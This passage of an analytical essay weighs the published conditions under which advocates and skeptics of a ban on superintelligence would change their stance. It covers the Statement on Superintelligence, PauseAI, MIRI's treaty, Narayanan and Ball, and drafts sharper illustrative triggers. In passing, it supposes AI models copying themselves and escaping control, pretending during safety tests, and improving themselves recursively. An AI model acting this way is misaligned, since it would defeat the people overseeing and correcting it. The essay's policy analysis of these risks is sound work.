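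By these tests, Anthropic's change was partly revision and partly retreat. The company made the change openly, gave a reason that its 2024 policy had anticipated, and hadn't announced that the old trigger had occurred. But outsiders couldn't tell how close the trigger was, because Anthropic held most of the evidence. The reason also wasn't new, unless Anthropic had expected rivals or governments to adopt similar rules and had learned that they wouldn't. The new condition is clearly weaker, because a pause now also depends on a "significant lead", and a company in a close race can always say that it doesn't have one.

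## How published conditions fare against the standards

Campaigners and scholars in the treaty debate have also said in public what would end a ban or change their minds. Six of their statements, three from each camp, are enough to try out the four standards. The quotations come from the campaigners' and scholars' own documents and recorded conversations, except the Statement on Superintelligence, which is quoted from a news report that printed it in full. The six are well-known examples rather than a survey, so others in either camp may have written better conditions.

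### Conditions for lifting a ban

In October 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and many others signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* prints the 30-word statement in full. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control.

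A supporter could see both conditions met without changing her mind about anything. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving toward a cliff edge in fog. A driver who promises to speed up once the fog clears has said when she will stop braking, but not what would convince her that there is no cliff or that the brakes don't work.

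Even as a rule for lifting a ban, the Statement fails the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant would still have to ask which scientists count, how many may dissent, and how safe is safe enough. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), Yann LeCun did not sign and has blamed recent incidents mainly on engineering failures. If most researchers came to agree with LeCun but Hinton and Bengio did not, the Statement's signatories could honestly disagree about whether there was a consensus.

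The Statement leaves public buy-in just as undefined. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the organization behind the Statement, says that 95 percent of Americans in one poll did not want a race to superintelligence. PauseAI (2024) cites 64 to 69 percent support for a pause. Opposing a race differs from supporting a pause, and the Statement doesn't specify which question to ask or what percentage would count as buy-in.

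Tegmark told Shapira in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* that the vagueness was deliberate. He wanted to establish that most people oppose an uncontrolled race, which would create the political will for experts to work out the law. That is a sensible way to build a coalition, but the signatories joined for different reasons. By Tegmark's account, the former military chief Mike Mullen worried about losing control of AI, others feared that workers would end up dependent on handouts, and religious leaders were concerned about human dignity. A consensus that people could control superintelligence would answer only Mullen's worry. Still, The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that a coalition repeated both conditions in March 2026.

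PauseAI has more than one version of its condition. Besides the "broad consensus" and "provably safe AI" mentioned earlier, its treaty proposal would allow companies to train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if the systems' safety "can be guaranteed". If the alignment problem is unsolvable, PauseAI wants nobody ever to train such systems. Consensus, proof and a guarantee are different standards. For example, most researchers could agree that a method was safe enough without anyone having proved it.

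A guarantee is also more than regulators usually demand. Dean Ball pointed out in the debate with Tegmark that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer to show that a plane's parts meet technical standards, not to prove that the plane won't crash. Tegmark's own example was nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. A company can meet a limit on risk like that one, but no company can guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

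PauseAI is much more precise about what the pause would cover. It would apply to models with more than 10¹² parameters, models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. The treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher works, is also more precise about its restrictions than about what would end them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, monitor training above 10²², and ban groups of more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored facilities. It lists only what the conditions for ending the restrictions "may include": years of success in alignment research, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project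 under global monitoring.

Critics who would rather keep building stronger models under tight international supervision object that this treaty has no exit plan. Defenders reply that its governing body can change the rules once researchers produce credible evidence of safety, and that the people deciding then will know more than anyone does now. The defenders have a point, since a rule written in 2025 might have relied on a test that researchers later abandoned, such as SWE-bench Verified. But giving the body power to end the ban doesn't specify the conditions for ending it. That body would be an Executive Council, initially with two members, the United States and China. Either government might vote to keep the ban because it was behind in AI, or to end it because it was ahead, whatever the evidence about safety.

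The critics also complain that the treaty restricts research that could allow it to end. They think that AI systems somewhat stronger than today's could do much of the safety work if people kept them under control. Scher and colleagues agree that this might work but call it "an irresponsible gamble". This disagreement could be a useful crux, because researchers can test whether closely controlled AI systems solve safety problems that people have failed to solve.

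### Giving up the belief that a ban is needed

A supporter could give up her stance because she no longer expects a ban to work, and MIRI's proposal contains good material for writing that condition. In it, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ about four years from now. The treaty would leave a set of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored, and running at half their top speed, they could do 10²⁴ operations in about two years.

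The treaty restricts research into AI algorithms partly to stop this trend. But if states signed it late, or researchers carried on in secret, small groups could eventually train dangerous models on unmonitored equipment. That would lower r in the earlier inequality, perhaps so far that the treaty was no longer worthwhile. Scher and colleagues describe this as a threat to the agreement, not as a point at which they would abandon it. They also expect that world leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A supporter could turn either problem into a mind-change condition by saying how many hidden chips, or how capable a model trained on 16 of them, would make her give up on the treaty.

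There is currently no ban on superintelligence to lift. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence on September 8, 2026, and that two members of the U.S. Congress announced similar legislation. Neither proposal appears to have become law.

### Evidence that would change a skeptic's forecast

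Arvind Narayanan has been unusually willing to say what evidence would weaken his own position. He thinks the outside world limits the pace of AI, because many systems can learn to handle unusual cases only by doing real tasks in real organizations. In April 2025, he discussed what might count against this view with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra worded most of the conditions, and Narayanan said how much each would matter to him.

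Cotra asked him about a fairly general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights and worked well enough that he would want to use it. He said it "would definitely be a big shift" and would significantly change his evaluation. She also asked him to imagine looking inside AI companies and finding AI systems rapidly being trusted with a wide range of decisions, working at the level of team leads, handling procurement and moving significant amounts of money. He called this "really strong evidence that would substantially change my views".

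The assistant trigger has a deadline, the end of 2026, but Narayanan judges whether it has been met, because the test is whether he would want to use the product. Companies already sell agents that can operate a web browser, and he does not appear to have said that any of them passes. Cotra also worried that companies might skip such products. They could put most of their effort into AI that speeds up AI research, earn just enough to keep going, and leave the assistant until better AI made it easy to build. In that case, a year without a good assistant would not be reassuring. Narayanan called this a fair concern but thought it unlikely, because he believes much of the learning has to happen through deployment.

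The trigger about AI companies avoids that problem because it depends on how they use AI themselves. Cotra called such information a crystal ball in 2025 and doubted that anyone would get it. METR's team at Anthropic now has some of it, and the company's figure of 26 percent suggests that AI is taking over some research decisions there. But the figure doesn't cover procurement or money, and a person still supervises the work.

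Narayanan could also explain away his trigger if it occurred. Earlier in the conversation, he predicted that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies", so he could say that the companies were a special case. The runaway model from the first section might not change his mind either, because he thinks people should assume that every model can copy itself and escape, and should build defenses that don't depend on preventing it.

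His answers about the assistant and the companies concern how fast AI will change the world. He doesn't say he would support a treaty if he turned out to be wrong about that. He might still oppose one, because he thinks governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom in order to prevent speculative risks.

Elsewhere in the conversation, Narayanan does connect evidence to policy. Cotra described a hypothetical randomized trial in which AI helped high school students make smallpox. No published trial appears to have found such a result. Narayanan would prefer to tighten the screening of DNA orders, but he could accept "some version of a pause" if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. A pause could do that only if open models, which anyone can download, were well behind the best closed ones. He also said that if cyberattackers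 gained on defenders as AI improved, people should perhaps consider "where to apply the brakes". One successful break-in, such as the Hugging Face attack, can't show whether attackers are gaining. Narayanan would like to see regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that the U.S. defense research agency DARPA held a decade ago.

He and Sayash Kapoor have made a broader concession. Their joint essay with the AI 2027 forecasters, published by Asterisk, says that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". This gives the trigger a definition and a deadline of about 2035. The outcome could count against either camp, because the AI 2027 forecasters think strong AGI is more likely than not to arrive in that time. No known system meets the definition yet.

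The wording is somewhat ambiguous, since a view can stop being useful without having been wrong. The larger problem is timing. If companies deployed strong AGI in June 2032 and governments then took 61 months to put a treaty into effect, as in the earlier example, its limits would begin in July 2037. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say what policy they would support in the meantime.

### Whether recursive self-improvement has begun

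Their essay also repeats the footnote conceding that they are more likely to be wrong "if RSI is achieved" (recursive self-improvement). Recursive self-improvement could occur before strong AGI, which would give governments more time. But people disagree about whether it has already occurred, partly because they define it differently.

Dean Ball's February 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, begins with OpenAI's claim that its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to build itself. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. They wanted these ready in case AI began improving itself faster than institutions could handle, as Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Two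 months later, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Yet his own company, Anthropic, has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback loops are not yet strong enough.

All of them could be right, because AI can start to improve AI long before that makes progress accelerate. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and companies keep the same staff and chips throughout. If each doubling also makes research 1.2 times faster, the next one takes 1.5 / 1.2, or 1.25 times as long, so progress slows down even though AI is improving AI. If each doubling makes research 1.8 times faster, the next takes 0.83 times as long, and progress keeps speeding up until something else limits it.

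Ball told 80,000 Hours that automated research is already real, but that a shortage of computing power will limit it for at least five years and that the easiest improvements to algorithms have probably already been made. He also thought that a model able to pursue a big idea for weeks or months was not especially close, and said he was quite uncertain about what would happen once AI could do all of the research. In the debate with Tegmark, he argued that people have always used iron to make better iron, and computers to make better computers, without a runaway process. Tegmark replied that people had always been part of those loops and had kept them slow. He compared AI research without people to the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb.

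Tegmark says to watch for the removal of people from the loop, and Anthropic rated none of its own research as free of human involvement. Recursive self-improvement began thousands of years ago if the term is used in the looser sense that covers iron. Narayanan and Kapoor would have a usable trigger if they named a speed. For example, they could say they would doubt their thesis if AI alone doubled the speed of two companies' research for a year. Waiting for that might take too long, so they could also name a smaller increase that would raise their doubts.

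### Dean Ball and the missing trigger

In the debate, Ball argued against a ban on superintelligence. He said any legal definition would cover useful systems, such as one that solved the great open problems of mathematics. He also thought nobody could learn whether superintelligence was safe without building large parts of it. Under a ban, he argued, only a specially approved group could do that, which would give that group a dangerous monopoly. He named no evidence in his opening or closing statement that would lead him to support a ban.

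Ball says that every regulatory system of this kind carries a "high burden of proof", but he doesn't say what would meet it. He gave a rough lower limit in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said he would want considerably more than 60 or 70 percent confidence in his picture of the future before recommending policies that affect many people. This refers to confidence in a whole picture of the future, not the chance of a catastrophe, so it is not a decision threshold in the earlier sense.

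Ball may name no trigger because he puts the chance that AI systems take control of the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. To reach the invented threshold of 10 percent, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1,000, and few single events are that decisive. A condition about the ban itself would suit him better. His worst fear is tyranny, and he thinks licensing AI could make it more likely, so he could describe safeguards that would make a ban acceptable. He said he would have been open to a statement asking companies for guarantees based on tests of their models, depending on the details.

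Ball made a prediction that others can check. He expects that by roughly 2030 a system will have largely solved mathematics, will outperform every human at coding and legal reasoning, and will speed up AI research, without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. If such a system did pose those dangers, Ball would have been wrong about something central to his case. The prediction is still open, and he hasn't tied it to any policy. His support for SB 53 after opposing SB 1047 shows that new evidence can change his position on a law, but he doesn't seem to have said beforehand what that evidence would be.

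### The six grades

In the table, "partly" means that a condition meets the standard in some cases or lacks an important piece. The grades apply to the published wording, not to what its authors might say if asked.

| Published condition | Specific | Outsiders can see it | Settles in time | Same rules for both camps | Stated response | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | Partly | Partly | No | Lift the ban | No ban in force |
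| PauseAI | No | Partly | Partly | No | Resume training | No pause in force |
| MIRI's treaty | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Loosen or lift the limits | No treaty |
| Narayanan on AI companies | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | None | Some evidence from Anthropic |
| Narayanan and Kapoor on strong AGI | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | None | Has not occurred |
| Ball on a ban | No trigger | No trigger | No trigger | No trigger | None | Nothing to check |

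All three supporters' conditions partly meet the timing standard. During a ban, they would be settled before anyone legally built superintelligence, but none has a date, so the ban could last forever. The Statement and PauseAI fail the fourth standard because they demand a consensus or a guarantee that AI is safe, but no comparable finding that it is dangerous. Tegmark defends this by comparing AI to medicines, whose makers have to demonstrate safety, but that comparison doesn't justify a standard that no evidence could meet. MIRI does a little better because Scher and colleagues list the treaty's own dangers and leave room for leaders to end it if it fails.

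Narayanan passes the fourth standard because he holds himself to the demand he makes of others. He told Cotra that people who call for intervention should propose a continuous indicator that everyone can observe. When she suggested one, he accepted that it could count as evidence against his view.

Supporters tend to say what they would do but not exactly what would trigger it. Narayanan and Kapoor give better triggers but don't say what policy should follow. This is probably because the campaigners were drafting demands for governments, while Narayanan was answering questions about how fast AI would change the world.

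### Rewriting a supporter's condition

The two rewrites that follow are illustrations. Their numbers are invented, and neither the Statement's signatories nor Narayanan have endorsed them.

A signatory who supports a ban mainly because she fears losing control of AI could make the Statement's conditions more specific. She could replace "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" with a vote by 15 named researchers, at least 12 of whom must agree that a method of control has worked on three successive generations of AI models, each more capable than the last. "Worked" would mean that a team trying to make the models escape control failed in at least 99 of 100 attempts. For public buy-in, she could require 60 percent support in a national survey whose question she publishes now.

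Next, she makes sure outsiders can see the result. The researchers take no money from AI companies and get the kind of access METR has at Anthropic. They publish how many voted each way and can answer "we could not tell" or "we were refused access".

The condition then has to settle before either kind of irreversible outcome occurs. The test uses weaker models in sealed facilities, so nobody needs to build superintelligence to run it. To reduce the danger of an endless ban, the panel votes every year, with a final vote on December 31, 2029. If the panel still cannot tell by then, she will support only a ban that expires after two years unless states renew it.

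Finally, she applies the same rules to both camps. Supporters choose five members of the panel, skeptics choose five, and those ten choose the rest. She agrees not to dismiss a favorable vote by saying that the models were only pretending, unless she has described beforehand how the pretense would show. Her condition now reads:

> If at least 12 of the 15 researchers find by December 31, 2029 that the method has worked, and at least 60 percent of the public agree in the survey, I will publicly withdraw my support for a ban within 30 days and back licensing instead.

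That is a condition for giving up her stance, not just for lifting a ban, because she would stop calling for a ban even if no government had passed one. Suppose she starts with a 25 percent estimate of catastrophe, like Nora, and gives the trigger a 10 percent chance of occurring if catastrophe is coming and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. If the trigger occurs, her estimate falls to about 5 percent, below the threshold of 10 percent.

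### Rewriting a skeptic's condition

A skeptic might agree with Narayanan that evidence from inside AI companies would matter. The published trigger is that AI systems are rapidly being trusted with decisions in "really broad domains". The skeptic could make this specific by counting decisions in five departments: research, engineering, sales, purchasing and finance. In each, he would take 200 decisions that the company's rules reserve for a team lead or someone more senior. The trigger would be met if, at two of three named companies, AI systems made at least half of these decisions in four of the five departments without a person approving them first.

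Companies could choose flattering samples, so Narayanan has outside evaluators draw them and publish the totals without needing the companies' permission. If a company refuses to give access, he will support a law that requires it to. He already favors this kind of transparency and considers it a much lighter measure than restricting open models.

Waiting until the share reaches half of all such decisions may be late to start negotiating a treaty, so the skeptic adds an earlier stage. He will support drafting a treaty and training inspectors if the share reaches a tenth. If the share doubled every year, it would take about 28 months to grow from a tenth to a half, which is how long the Montreal Protocol took to negotiate. If it doubled every six months, negotiators would have only 14 months, so the evaluators take new samples twice a year.

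To hold himself to the rules he sets for supporters, he gives up Narayanan's way out and agrees not to say afterwards that AI companies are a special case. He also asks supporters to lower their estimates if the share stays below a tenth until the end of 2028. The response comes from Narayanan's answer about smallpox:

> If evaluators find by December 31, 2028 that AI systems make at least half of these decisions, I will within 30 days publicly support an international pause on training more capable models. If they find a tenth, I will support preparing the treaty.

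Suppose he starts at 1 percent, like Sam, and thinks the main trigger has a 60 percent chance of occurring if catastrophe is coming and a 4 percent chance if it isn't. If the trigger occurs, his estimate rises to about 13 percent and crosses the same threshold. If he and the signatory were mistaken, each would have a 60 percent chance of finding out. Anthropic's 26 percent would not meet even his earlier stage, because it covers one kind of work at one company.
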